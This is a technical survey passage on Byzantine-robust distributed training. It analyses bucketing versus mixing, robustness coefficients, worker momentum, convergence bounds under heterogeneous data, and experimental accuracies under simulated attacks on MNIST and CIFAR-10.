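Bucketing works well on the example with 500 honest workers at −1, 500 at +1 and one Byzantine worker at +1. With s = 2, about half of the groups contain one input of each sign and average to 0. The median of the group averages is 0, whereas the median of the inputs is 1. Any shuffle that produces at least two mixed pairs gives this result.

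Bucketing does less well with few inputs. For the honest inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6 and a Byzantine input of 54, s = 2 gives two pairs and a single input. The median of the bucket means is between 3.5 and 6, depending on the shuffle. Its average squared error over all 15 groupings is 1.5, compared with 1 for the plain median.

Allouah and colleagues note that bucketing resembles the median-of-means estimator from statistics, which splits a sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Bucketing followed by the coordinate-wise median does this in every coordinate. A statistician can group independent draws from one distribution in any order, but workers with different data are not interchangeable, so the server has to shuffle before grouping.

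### A criterion for random inputs

Karimireddy and colleagues prove their results for a third criterion, the (δmax, c)-agnostic robust aggregator. Let δ = f/n be the Byzantine share, with δ ≤ δmax < 1/2. The honest inputs are random vectors, and the expected squared distance between any two of them is at most ρ². The output F must then satisfy

E ‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ²

The expectation is over the randomness in the inputs and any randomness in the rule. "Agnostic" means the rule may use δ but not ρ. Centred clipping satisfies the inequality for δ up to 0.1 but is not agnostic, because its clipping radius depends on ρ.

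Unlike λ and κ, the constant c multiplies the Byzantine share, so a rule with a bounded c is order-optimal when f/n is small. The medians have no bounded c. In the example with 1,001 workers, the squared error is 1, δ is 1/1,001 and ρ² is 4, so c must be at least 250, and this minimum grows with n.

Allouah and colleagues show that every (f, κ)-robust rule meets the criterion with

c = κn/(2f)

The expected variance of S is at most ρ²/2, by the identity used to convert κ to λ. The expected squared error is therefore at most κρ²/2, which equals cδρ² with c = κ/(2δ). With its exact κ, the trimmed mean meets the criterion without bucketing and has c = n/(2(n − 2f)), or about 0.83 when 20% of the inputs are Byzantine.

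Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, relax the condition on the inputs. They bound the average squared distance over all honest pairs, not the distance of every pair. For a rule that makes no random choices, their version is equivalent to (f, κ)-robustness with

κ = 2c · (f/n) · (n − f)/(n − f − 1)

This follows because fixed inputs are a special case of random ones, and for fixed inputs the average over pairs is a multiple of the variance. The expectation in the criterion therefore matters only for rules that are themselves randomized, such as bucketing.

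### The expected fall in variance

Consider two groups that contain only honest inputs. Match their members one to one, and write the difference between the group averages as

y − y' = (1/s) · Σ (aₜ − bₜ)

Squaring this gives s squared distances and the cross terms, which are inner products of aₜ − bₜ with aᵤ − bᵤ. A random shuffle is equally likely to place aₜ and bₜ in either order, and swapping them reverses the sign of the cross term, so the cross terms average to zero. This leaves 1/s times the average squared distance between two honest inputs. Karimireddy and colleagues state this result for independent inputs. Gorbunov and colleagues give the full proof and show that the inputs need not be independent.

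The average of an honest group also equals the honest mean in expectation. By the standard formula for sampling without replacement, its expected squared distance from that mean is

(V/s) · (n − f − s)/(n − f − 1)

where V is the honest variance. For the honest inputs 2, 3, 5 and 6, the six possible pairs have averages from 2.5 to 5.5. Their variance is 0.83, a third of the original 2.5.

### The rules that bucketing repairs

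Karimireddy and colleagues set the group size s to δmax/δ, rounded down, which is the largest size the rule can tolerate. In their constants, ν is a safety margin that the user chooses.

| Rule after bucketing | Tolerated share δmax | Published c |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1/4 − ν | 4/(3ν(1/4 − ν)) |
| Geometric median | 1/2 − ν | 1/(ν(1/2 − ν)) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1/2 − ν | d/(ν(1/2 − ν)) |

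The constants for the two medians are smaller than the proof supports. For the geometric median, substituting 1/s = δ/(1/2 − ν) into ρ²/(sν²) gives c = 1/(ν²(1/2 − ν)), but the last line of the proof has ν in place of ν². With ν = 1/4, the correct c is 64, not 16. It is still bounded for a fixed margin.

The factor d for the coordinate-wise median comes from bounding each coordinate's variance by ρ², even though ρ² already covers the total variance across all d coordinates. Karimireddy and colleagues suspected that the factor was an artefact of this kind. Gorbunov and colleagues kept it when they restated the theorem, but summing the actual variances of the coordinates removes it, as in the 2023 proof for κ.

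Krum tolerates only a quarter because its choice depends on the inputs. The bound on the expected distance holds for any fixed honest group, but Krum might select whichever honest group is farthest from the mean. The expected squared distance of that group can be larger by a factor of about n/s. Karimireddy and colleagues avoid this factor with an argument that works only below one quarter. Since s is δmax/δ rounded down, their theorem covers Krum with s = 2 only if fewer than one worker in eight is Byzantine. The κ that Allouah and colleagues proved for Krum, however, holds for any f < n/2.

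A calculation with κ covers all rules at once. As in the proof for mixing, the rule adds its own error to the shift of the honest groups' mean, and the same inequality combines the two. If s divides n and the rule has coefficient κ' for n/s inputs, f of them Byzantine, then

E ‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ (κ' + 1)/s · V

This holds even if the Byzantine workers see the grouping before they choose their vectors, because κ' already allows for the worst Byzantine inputs in each grouping. It does require that the honest inputs not depend on the shuffle.

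### The price and the choice of s

One Byzantine input can control the average of its group. If all f Byzantine inputs land in different groups, they contaminate f of the n/s groups, so the Byzantine share rises from f/n to sf/n. Allouah and colleagues conclude that s can be at most n/(2f), rounded down. When n/(2f) is a whole number, s must be smaller than that, because otherwise exactly half of the groups could be Byzantine. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same effect as a drop in the breakdown point, the smallest Byzantine share that can make a rule fail. With s = 2, it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the worst case.

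With n = 17, f = 4 and s = 2, there are nine groups, consisting of eight pairs and a single input. In about 66% of shuffles, the four Byzantine inputs land in four different groups, so 24% of the inputs contaminate 44% of the groups. Any honest input paired with a Byzantine one is lost as well.

The trimmed mean then keeps only one of the nine values in each coordinate, so it equals the median. Allouah and colleagues report identical figures for both in this setting. The two rules also coincide for f = 2 and s = 4, which gives five groups.

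The coordinate-wise median has κ* = 1.6 for 4 Byzantine inputs among 17, but κ* = 4 for 4 among 9. Bucketing halves the variance, but that does not make up for this increase. The loss is greater for the trimmed mean, whose coefficient is 0.44 without bucketing. Bucketing cannot improve the trimmed mean's worst case for any n and f, even in expectation, because the lower bound that the trimmed mean attains also holds for randomized rules.

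For the coordinate-wise median with n = 100, the limits on the expected squared error, as a multiple of V, are:

| Group size s | Groups | f = 1 | f = 5 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bucketing, exact κ*) | 100 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.50 | no guarantee |
| 10 | 10 | 0.18 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| 25 | 4 | 0.06 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

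Larger groups reduce the variance but also shrink the honest majority that the rule relies on. For large n and f, these effects balance at a group size of about n/(3.4f), where the limit is about 12f/n. At that size, the median is order-optimal in expectation. At a Byzantine share of 10%, however, no group size in the table improves on the guarantee that the median has without bucketing.

Karimireddy and colleagues recommend s = 2, which they found good enough in their experiments, and Gorbunov and colleagues follow them. A fixed s = 2 does not make the median order-optimal, however small f/n is. If 28% of ten thousand honest workers send 1 and the others send 0, about 52% of the pairs contain only zeros, so the median of the pair averages is almost certainly 0. The honest mean is 0.28, so the squared error is about 0.39 times the variance, even without an attack. For the median to be order-optimal,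 s has to grow as the Byzantine share shrinks.

### Worst-case and expected guarantees

Allouah and colleagues object that bucketing reduces the variance only on average over shuffles. For any given shuffle, there are inputs whose variance it does not reduce, even if every worker is honest. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0, 4, 4, 8 and 8, and the shuffle pairs equal values. The group averages are 0, 4 and 8, with the same variance as the inputs, about 10.7. A larger group size s does not help, since the values within each group can still be equal. They argue that Byzantine workers can do the most damage in training steps where bucketing fails to reduce the variance.

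The example is correct, but its inputs were chosen after the shuffle. In training, the honest inputs do not depend on the server's shuffle, and only one of the 15 ways to pair these six values fails to reduce the variance. With twenty workers and ten different values, each held by two workers, the chance is about one in 650 million. Complete failure is therefore very unlikely, although many shuffles reduce the variance by less than the average amount.

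The two kinds of guarantee can still differ widely. For the coordinate-wise median with n = 100, f = 5 and s = 5, the expected squared error is at most 0.50V. But an unlucky shuffle can produce six groups of only 1s, nine of only 0s, and five that each contain four honest 0s and a huge Byzantine value. The median is then 1 and the honest mean is 30/95, so the squared error is about 2.2V. No shuffle can push the error above about 3.2V, because averaging within groups never increases the total squared distance from the honest mean by more than the loss of the contaminated groups allows. Without bucketing, the median's worst-case coefficient is 1.07. Bucketing at least halves it in expectation but at least doubles it for the worst shuffle. For the same n and f, mixing guarantees an error of at most 0.66V on every input.

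Allouah and colleagues also measured this instability. At each step of an image-classification run with 17 workers, 2 of them Byzantine, they divided the aggregation error by the standard deviation of the honest inputs. The ratio was consistently lower, and more stable, with mixing than with bucketing. They add that if every worker computed its exact gradient, sampling noise would disappear but the randomness of the shuffle would remain.

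The server draws a new shuffle at each step, so an unlucky grouping does not persist, whereas a rule without randomness can favour the same workers throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues recorded which workers Krum selected in a run with 20 workers, some of which trained on wrong labels. Krum almost always selected a Byzantine worker without bucketing, but its selections were spread more evenly with groups of two or three. They contrast bucketing with BASGD, Yang and Li's method for workers that report at different times. BASGD also averages inputs in groups, but it reassigns workers to groups only after a time limit, so an unrepresentative group can last for many steps.

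Bucketing also saves computation. Krum's running time falls from n²d to (n/s)²d, a factor of 25 for s = 5, while mixing always needs n²d operations to compute the pairwise distances. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) repeats the objection that bucketing can fail in some steps, but says mixing takes too much computation for large-scale training. For a server with thousands of workers and few Byzantine ones, bucketing with large groups is a reasonable way to repair a median. If a single bad aggregate would be harmful, as when a server combines vectors only once, a guarantee that holds for every input is worth the extra computation. The trimmed mean provides such a guarantee in time nd, without bucketing or mixing.

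## From aggregation error to training error

The coefficients λ and κ limit the error of a single aggregation, but a training run aggregates thousands of times. Even with a small coefficient, the error at each step can be as large as a fixed multiple of the honest inputs' spread. With stochastic gradients, noise keeps that spread large even when the model is nearly optimal.

### Small errors that add up

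Suppose all honest workers draw from the same data, and the noise in each gradient has standard deviation σ. The noise in the honest average changes direction from step to step, so its effects largely cancel, but an attacker can push the aggregate in the same direction at every step.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and the loss θ²/2, so its gradient is θ. Let n = 25 and f = 5, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, and let the Byzantine workers always send very low numbers. The trimmed mean drops these along with the five highest honest values, so its output is on average about 0.4σ too low. The model then settles near θ = 0.4σ, where the error cancels the true gradient, instead of at the minimum, θ = 0. A smaller learning rate only makes it get there more slowly. Switching to a rule with a smaller κ is not possible, because the trimmed mean already has the smallest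 possible κ.

Medians can have a constant error from noise even without an attack. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* gives the example of noisy values with density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1. Their mean is 1.5 and their median is about 1.26, so with many workers the median is about 0.24 too low at every step.

The same paper proves a limit for every method that ignores which worker sent which vector in earlier rounds. For some losses with curvature of at least μ, such a method's final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order (f/n) · σ²/μ. The proof covers a run of t steps only if at least 4(1 + log t) workers are Byzantine, which is 32 workers for 1,000 steps. Within one round, a slightly low vector looks like ordinary noise, and only a record of past rounds can reveal that the same workers send low vectors every time.

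### Worker momentum

Momentum gives the server such a record without requiring it to store anything. Each honest worker i keeps a running average mᵢ of its gradients gᵢ and sends that average to the server:

mᵢ(new) = β · mᵢ + (1 − β) · gᵢ

The average starts at zero, and the momentum coefficient β is between 0 and 1. A gradient from k steps ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ, so mᵢ is roughly an average of the last 1/(1 − β) gradients, which is 10 for β = 0.9 and 100 for β = 0.99. The server applies its aggregation rule to the vectors mᵢ, and Byzantine workers can still send anything.

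**Why honest vectors draw together.** All honest workers compute their gradients at the same θ. If their data come from the same distribution, they share the same true gradient, which cancels when one momentum is subtracted from another. Only averaged noise remains, and after the first steps its variance is

σ² · (1 − β)/(1 + β)

For β = 0.99 this is about σ²/200, so the standard deviation falls to 0.07σ. The trimmed mean's error in the example above falls in proportion, from 0.4σ to about 0.03σ.

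The workers have to do this averaging themselves. If the server averaged its outputs over time instead, the aggregation rule would still receive inputs with the full spread σ, and averaging would not remove a constant error from the outputs.

Too much momentum is harmful because mᵢ includes gradients computed at earlier versions of the model. The average age of these gradients is β/(1 − β) steps, or 99 steps for β = 0.99. If the model changes quickly, the honest workers agree closely with each other, but on an outdated gradient.

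Let K be the smoothness constant of the loss, meaning that the gradient changes by at most K times the distance θ moves. With learning rate γ, the lag is then at most about γKβ/(1 − β) times the length of the longest recent output. Farhadkhani and colleagues choose β = √(1 − 24γK), which keeps this factor below 1/12. A smaller learning rate therefore allows averaging over more steps. Their proof tracks the loss plus a multiple of the squared lag, because the loss alone does not show whether the momentums still lag.

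### The 2022 theorem for identically distributed data

Farhadkhani and colleagues assume that f < n/2, that the loss is smooth, and that all honest workers sample from one distribution. Honest gradients are right on average, with noise variance of at most σ². After T steps the server returns a randomly chosen model from those it has visited. With suitable γ and β, the expected squared length of the true gradient at that model is of order

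√( (σ²/T) · ( 1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f) ) )

where λ is the resilience coefficient of the rule. The hidden constants depend on K and on the starting model. The result concerns the gradient because finding the minimum of a non-convex loss is infeasible in general, and a point with zero gradient may be a saddle point.

The bound goes to zero as T grows for every rule with a finite λ. A larger λ therefore slows training but does not limit the final accuracy. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the inner bracket. The term 1/(n − f) comes from the noise in the honest average and would be there without any attack. The term λ²(n − f) comes from the aggregation error, and its factor n − f comes from converting the diameter to a variance, as described earlier.

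### The 2023 theorems for different data

Averaging over time does not remove differences between the workers' data, because these persist from step to step. In Allouah and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the variance of the honest momentums includes the term 3G², where G is the heterogeneity bound. No choice of β reduces this term.

The effect is clearest without noise, when every honest worker sends its full gradient. Let g be the mean of these gradients, R the output of an (f, κ)-robust rule, and 1/K the learning rate.

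1. By smoothness, one step changes the honest workers' average loss by at most (‖R − g‖² − ‖g‖²)/(2K). The loss therefore falls whenever the gradient is longer than the aggregation error.
2. By robustness, ‖R − g‖² is at most κ times the variance of the honest gradients, and so at most κG².
3. Adding up all T steps, the total fall in the loss cannot exceed its initial distance A from the lowest possible value. Hence

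average of ‖g‖² over the run ≤ κG² + 2KA/T

The last term vanishes with more steps, but κG² does not. An error of κG² can remain even with three workers. Suppose two are honest, with losses (θ − 1)²/2 and (θ + 1)²/2. Their gradients are θ − 1 and θ + 1, with mean θ, so G = 1. The server uses the median, which has κ = 1 for n = 3 and f = 1. If the Byzantine worker always sends θ + 1, the median is θ + 1 and the model converges to −1. The mean honest gradient there is −1, and its square is 1, which equals κG².

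Allouah and colleagues state the result for a single model, the one at which the aggregate was shortest, with a floor of 4κG². The last step of their proof treats the aggregate at that model as if it were the true gradient, and the same three workers show that the constant 4 is too small:

- Start at θ = 2.9. The Byzantine worker copies θ − 1, so the median is 1.9 and the model moves to 1.
- From then on it copies whichever honest gradient is farther from zero. The median alternates between 2 and −2, and the model between 1 and −1.
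- The shortest aggregate is 1.9, so the server returns the starting model, where the squared gradient is 8.4.

Accounting for the aggregation error once more gives a floor of 9κG², which is still of order κG². The server can avoid this problem by returning a randomly chosen model from those visited during training, which gives an expected floor of κG².

For stochastic gradients with worker momentum, the corresponding theorem bounds the expected squared gradient by a quantity of order

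κG² + √( (σ²/T) · ( κ + 1/(n − f) ) ) + 1/T

The noise now affects only the terms that vanish.

**The lower bound.** No algorithm can avoid a floor of this kind. Allouah and colleagues consider n − f workers with the loss ‖θ‖²/2 and f workers with the loss ‖θ − z‖²/2, for some vector z. As in the lower bounds on λ and κ, the server cannot tell whether the Byzantine workers are those f workers or f of the others, so it returns the same model in both cases. At that model, the honest gradients in the two cases differ by fz/(n − f), so one of them has at least half that length. For the longest z that the limit G allows, the squared gradient is at least

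(1/4) · f/(n − 2f) · G²

and therefore at least of order (f/n)G². The trimmed mean's exact coefficient is κ* = f/(n − 2f), so its floor κG² is only four times this lower bound, for every f < n/2.

### What the theorems imply for the five rules

If all workers have the same data, the 2022 and 2023 theorems differ only in their measure of the aggregation error. The 2022 bound contains λ²(n − f), and the 2023 bound contains κ instead. The table gives the values of both terms for 10% Byzantine workers and a large d. Apart from constants, the number of training steps is proportional to these values.

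| Rule | λ²(n − f), n = 100 | λ²(n − f), n = 1,000 | κ from published results, n = 100 | κ from published results, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 4.4 | 44 | 8.9 | 89 |
| Trimmed mean | 400 | 40,000 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| MeaMed | 1,600 | 160,000 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Geometric median | 362 | 3,620 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

Farhadkhani and colleagues concluded that with few Byzantine workers the medians' error grows as σ√(n/T), so adding workers slows training. For the coordinate-wise median in high dimension, their λ gives even faster growth, proportional to n. The growth disappears in the 2023 theorem, which covers the same rules and momentum method, so it came from bounding the error by the diameter and then converting the diameter to a variance. The medians still gain little from additional workers, because their κ never falls below 1/3.

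Under the 2022 bound, the trimmed mean needs about 90 times as many steps as MDA when n = 100. Under the 2023 bound, MDA needs more steps than the trimmed mean, and the exact coefficients widen this gap, with 0.125 for the trimmed mean and at least 2.4 for MDA. One or two honest outliers can cause MDA's growth with n, so, unlike the medians' growth, it is not an artefact of the proof.

However, ordinary noise may contain no such outliers. If it is spread evenly over many coordinates, all honest momentums are about equally far apart, and their squared diameter is only about twice the variance. MDA's λ of 0.22 then limits its squared error to about 0.1 times the variance. MDA's poor rate is a concern mainly when the noise has heavy tails or a few workers hold unusual data.

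The exact κ of the trimmed mean also lets us calculate how much Byzantine workers slow training. With identical data and n = 100, the bracket κ + 1/(n − f) is about twice 1/(n − f) for f = 1, and about twelve times for f = 10. If 10% of the workers are Byzantine, going from 100 to 1,000 workers reduces the bracket only from 0.136 to 0.126.

### Heterogeneity that grows with the gradient

The limit G has to hold for every θ, and this fails even for simple models. *Robust Distributed Learning* gives an example from least-squares regression in which one honest worker has the loss θ²/2 and the other's loss does not depend on θ. Their gradients are θ and 0, with variance θ²/4, so no finite G is large enough. The paper therefore uses a weaker condition with a second constant B:

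honest variance ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L(θ)‖²

where ∇L is the average of the honest gradients. In the example, G = 0 and B = 1 are sufficient.

Under this condition, the squared aggregation error can be as large as κG² + κB²‖∇L(θ)‖². If κB² ≥ 1, the error can be as long as the gradient itself, even far from the minimum, and the argument that the loss falls no longer works. If κB² < 1, the floor becomes

κG²/(1 − κB²)

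and the term that vanishes with T also grows by the factor 1/(1 − κB²). It is an open question whether this slowdown is unavoidable.

*Robust Distributed Learning* also proves that no algorithm can give a guarantee once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²). For B = 1, this limit is one third, compared with the usual one half. For convex losses, B² = 2K_max/μ − 1 always suffices, where K_max is the largest smoothness constant among the honest workers and μ measures the curvature of the average loss. With K_max/μ = 50, a guarantee based on this value requires that fewer than 1 in 101 workers be Byzantine.

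A rule with κ = f/(n − 2f) would reach the limit exactly, since κB² < 1 is then equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²). The paper identifies no such rule and claims the optimal order of error only for smaller Byzantine shares. The exact coefficient calculated earlier shows that the trimmed mean is such a rule. Gradient descent with the trimmed mean therefore tolerates every Byzantine share below 1/(2 + B²), and its error floor of f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G² is four times the paper's lower bound for the squared gradient.

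### How many steps are unavoidable

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* separates the error into a part that never vanishes and a part that more steps can reduce. For non-convex losses, bringing the second part of the gradient's length below ε takes a number of steps of order at least

(KA/ε²) · ( 1 + (σ²/ε²) · ( κ + 1/(n − f) ) )

with A again the initial distance from the lowest loss. The paper gives a method that matches this up to logarithmic factors by reducing the noise in the workers' gradients. The 2023 momentum theorem was already close, with one additional term. For strongly convex losses, the paper's method uses Nesterov's acceleration, and its bounds exceed the lower bounds by powers of K/μ.

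These lower bounds apply to the worst rule with a given κ, and a particular rule may do better. For identical data, the paper cites a 2018 lower bound by Alistarh and colleagues that holds even for the best possible rule and has (f/n)² in place of κ. At a Byzantine share of 10%, (f/n)² is 0.01, while κ is at least 0.125, so the two results don't rule out faster methods.

Correcting each worker's momentum for its lag can speed up training. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* shows that this improves the rate for identical data from T^(−1/2) to T^(−2/3). Farhadkhani and colleagues note that the correction needs stronger assumptions about the noise than their own theorem does.

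### Attackers that change and networks without a server

All the momentum results assume that the same workers are Byzantine throughout. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) examines attacks that move from worker to worker. A worker's momentum stays partly corrupted after the attack moves on, and for β = 0.99 the corruption takes about 69 steps to halve. Once every worker has been attacked, all the momentums can carry the same bias, in which case no aggregation rule can recover the true direction.

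In the paper's simulation, three workers send momentums over 3,000 rounds, and the server takes their average or their coordinate-wise median. Under the moving attack, the model drifts to poor solutions, and it drifts further when the attack is stronger. Averaging over many rounds is therefore risky if attackers can take over new machines during training.

Without a server, each machine computes its own aggregate, so the machines' models can drift apart. The machines then compute gradients at different θ, so the true gradients no longer cancel in the difference between two honest machines' momentums. Decentralised methods therefore add several rounds of message exchange to each training step to bring the honest machines' vectors close together.

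Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, study such exchanges for the geometric median, with at most a third of the machines Byzantine. They prove that the machines may never come closer to agreement if each one takes the geometric median of the minimum-diameter subset of the vectors it has received.

In their alternative, each machine discards extreme values in every coordinate, which leaves a box inside the range of the honest inputs. The machine intersects this box with a second box around the geometric medians of all large enough subsets, and moves to the midpoint of the intersection. The honest machines' vectors then converge, and the result approximates the honest geometric median to within a factor of 2√d of the best achievable. That factor is 2,000 for a model with a million parameters, so the method guarantees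 agreement much more strongly than accuracy.

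## What the training experiments show

Unlike a resilience guarantee, which covers every possible attack, an experiment tests only the attacks that researchers have programmed. They simulate a server and its workers, let some of the workers attack, and measure how many test images the trained model classifies correctly. The usual datasets are MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs. Both have ten classes, so guessing gives about 10% accuracy.

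### Simulated attacks

Most experiments use some of these five attacks:

| Attack | What each Byzantine worker sends |
|---|---|
| Small shift ("a little is enough") | The honest mean, shifted in every coordinate by η times the honest standard deviation |
| Scaled reversal ("fall of empires") | 1 − η times the honest mean |
| Sign flipping | The honest mean, or the worker's own gradient, with its sign reversed |
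| Label flipping | A gradient computed on wrong labels, with each digit k relabelled as 9 − k |
| Imitation ("mimic") | A copy of one honest worker's vector |

η sets the strength of an attack. A small shift is hard to filter out because it stays within the spread of the honest workers' vectors, and it does damage by pointing in the same direction at every step. Label flipping requires no knowledge of the other workers.

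In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues fixed the attack strength η in advance, at 1 for the small shift and 1.1 for the scaled reversal. In 2023, Allouah and colleagues let the attackers try a range of values for η at each step and use the one that moved the server's output farthest from the honest mean. Even these attackers searched along a single line and looked only one step ahead, so the measured damage is a lower bound on what the worst attacker could do.

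### Momentum when all workers have the same data

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the five rules and Krum* on MNIST with 15 workers and on CIFAR-10 with 25. Five workers are Byzantine in the main results for both datasets. They also tested comparative gradient elimination (CGE) and centred clipping, which they do not count as resilient. They varied the momentum coefficient β from 0 to 0.999 and repeated every experiment with five random seeds, for a total of 7,560 training runs.

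The experiments include MDA only where it was computationally feasible. With 15 workers, it was feasible even when seven were Byzantine, which leaves 6,435 subsets to check. If MDA was omitted anywhere, it was probably on CIFAR-10, where there are more subsets and the model is larger.

Without momentum, some attacks, such as the small shift, badly damaged training even when the server used a resilient rule. With momentum at β = 0.99, the resilient rules came close to the accuracy of an attack-free run under all four attacks tested. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) also notes that a robust rule is not enough by itself, because specially designed attacks can get past it.

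Momentum did not help CGE, which did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with β = 0 and β = 0.99. Its effect on centred clipping was mixed. Setting β = 0.99 protected centred clipping from the small shift but made it much worse under label flipping, while β = 0.9 worked against all four attacks on MNIST. When seven of the 15 workers were Byzantine, the most that any rule can tolerate, the resilient rules needed β = 0.999 and more training steps.

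For n = 15 and f = 5, the published λ is 1 for MDA, 2.2 for the geometric median, 3.2 for the trimmed mean, 4.7 for the coordinate-wise median and 6.3 for MeaMed. With strong momentum, these differences hardly affected the final accuracy. This agrees with the 2022 theorem, in which λ affects only the speed of training. Strong momentum also leaves little variance among the honest workers' vectors for λ to multiply.

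### Uneven data without an attack

Robust rules can lose accuracy even when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the MNIST images by digit before dividing them among the workers, so each worker saw only a few digits. In one test, 20 honest workers trained on data in which each digit was rarer than the one before. In another, all digits were equally common, and five of the 25 workers imitated an honest one. The table gives the accuracies in per cent, with and without bucketing in pairs.

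| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Imitation | Imitation, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Without an attack, the coordinate-wise median's accuracy was 18 points below the plain average's. According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a model with accuracy this low has learned only the two or three most common digits. When every worker had the same mix of digits, the coordinate-wise median reached 97.7%, so the uneven split caused most of the loss. This sensitivity to differences between workers' data explains the medians' poor κ at small f.

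The plain average did well in both tests, but this does not show that it is safe. Attackers who imitate an honest worker only give that worker extra weight in the average. An attacker who knew that the server was averaging would send a huge vector instead.

Karimireddy and colleagues also ran 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, under all five types of attack. Bucketing improved almost every rule under every attack. Momentum alone was not enough against the small shift and the scaled reversal on uneven data. They recommend centred clipping and set its radius to 10/(1 − β) in all runs. If a good radius is hard to find, they suggest the geometric median with bucketing and momentum.

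### Bucketing and mixing under tuned attacks

Allouah and colleagues tested bucketing under harder conditions and compared it with nearest-neighbour mixing. They used 17 workers, four of them Byzantine, and split MNIST so unevenly that a worker might hold mostly one digit. They trained with β = 0.9 and recorded each run's highest accuracy. Without Byzantine workers, the plain average reached 98.03%. The next table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across the five attacks, in per cent.

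| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 |

Every rule had its highest worst-case accuracy with mixing, although the mixing theorem does not guarantee an improvement for n = 17 and f = 4. For Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, mixing also gave the highest accuracy under each attack.

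Mixing lost only with the geometric median:

- Under the small shift, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with mixing.
- Under sign flipping, it reached 91.3% with bucketing and 86.3% with mixing.
- Under label flipping and imitation, bucketing was ahead of mixing by 2.0 and 0.5 points, less than the variation between seeds.

Testing against a single attack can therefore be misleading. Under the small shift, the geometric median alone did better than any other combination in the table, and adding bucketing reduced its accuracy to 39.8%. Under sign flipping, the geometric median with bucketing did best, and without bucketing its accuracy fell to 57.9%.

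Bucketing helped nearly every rule in the experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues, but here it lowered the geometric median's worst case by 18 points. One likely reason is that the attackers here could tune the strength of their attacks. Another is that Byzantine workers can contaminate a larger share of the groups here, where four among 17 workers can affect four of nine groups (44%), compared with five of 13 (38%) for the five among 25 in the Karimireddy experiments. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean have the same figure because they become the same rule after bucketing in this setup.

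A calculation suggests why sign flipping is so harmful to coordinate-wise rules on uneven data. Suppose the 13 honest values in one coordinate have mean μ and are spread much more widely than μ. The four Byzantine values, all equal to −μ, then usually lie near the middle of the sorted list. The trimmed mean drops four values at each end, all of them honest, and keeps five honest and four Byzantine values. If the five honest values average about μ, the output is

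(5μ − 4μ)/9 = μ/9

The plain average would return (13μ − 4μ)/17, or about 0.53μ, so trimming makes the step almost five times shorter. The median is often one of the Byzantine values, and the step then points in the wrong direction. In the experiment, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median reached only 27.5% and 28.0% under this attack.

### Measured aggregation error

Allouah and colleagues found a lower ratio of aggregation error to honest standard deviation with mixing than with bucketing. The coefficient κ limits the square of this ratio. The runs used CIFAR-10, moderately uneven data and two Byzantine workers among 17, and the result held under both the small-shift and scaled-reversal attacks.

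Under the small shift, the accuracies agreed with this measurement. With bucketing, the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median ended near 10%, no better than guessing, while all the rules with mixing did much better. Even when the data were only slightly uneven, the coordinate-wise median with bucketing stayed at 10% and the geometric median barely reached 30%. Label flipping was a much weaker attack, and all the combinations still learned well, although more slowly with bucketing than with mixing.

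In further runs on MNIST, mixing also gave consistently good results with MDA, MeaMed and Multi-Krum. Some of these runs had six or eight Byzantine workers and less uneven data. Bucketing could not help in those runs because each group could contain only one input.

### MDA and the geometric median with and without a server

In 2025, Cambus and colleagues trained models on ten machines, one or two of which sent reversed gradients. They compared MDA with a variant that returns the geometric median of the minimum-diameter set instead of its mean. They also tested Krum, Multi-Krum and two versions of the box method described in the previous section, one based on means and one on geometric medians.

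With a server, one Byzantine machine and similar data on every machine, MDA, its variant and both box methods exceeded 91% on MNIST. In the hardest test, two machines were Byzantine and each machine held at most two digits. The results were:

| Rule | Accuracy with two Byzantine machines and very uneven data |
|---|---|
| MDA | did not converge |
| Krum | 30% |
| Multi-Krum, averaging three inputs | 39% |
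| Box methods, both versions | 57% |
| MDA with a geometric median | the highest, but unstable |

MDA and its variant choose their set of vectors by the same criterion, so MDA failed partly because it takes the mean of that set.

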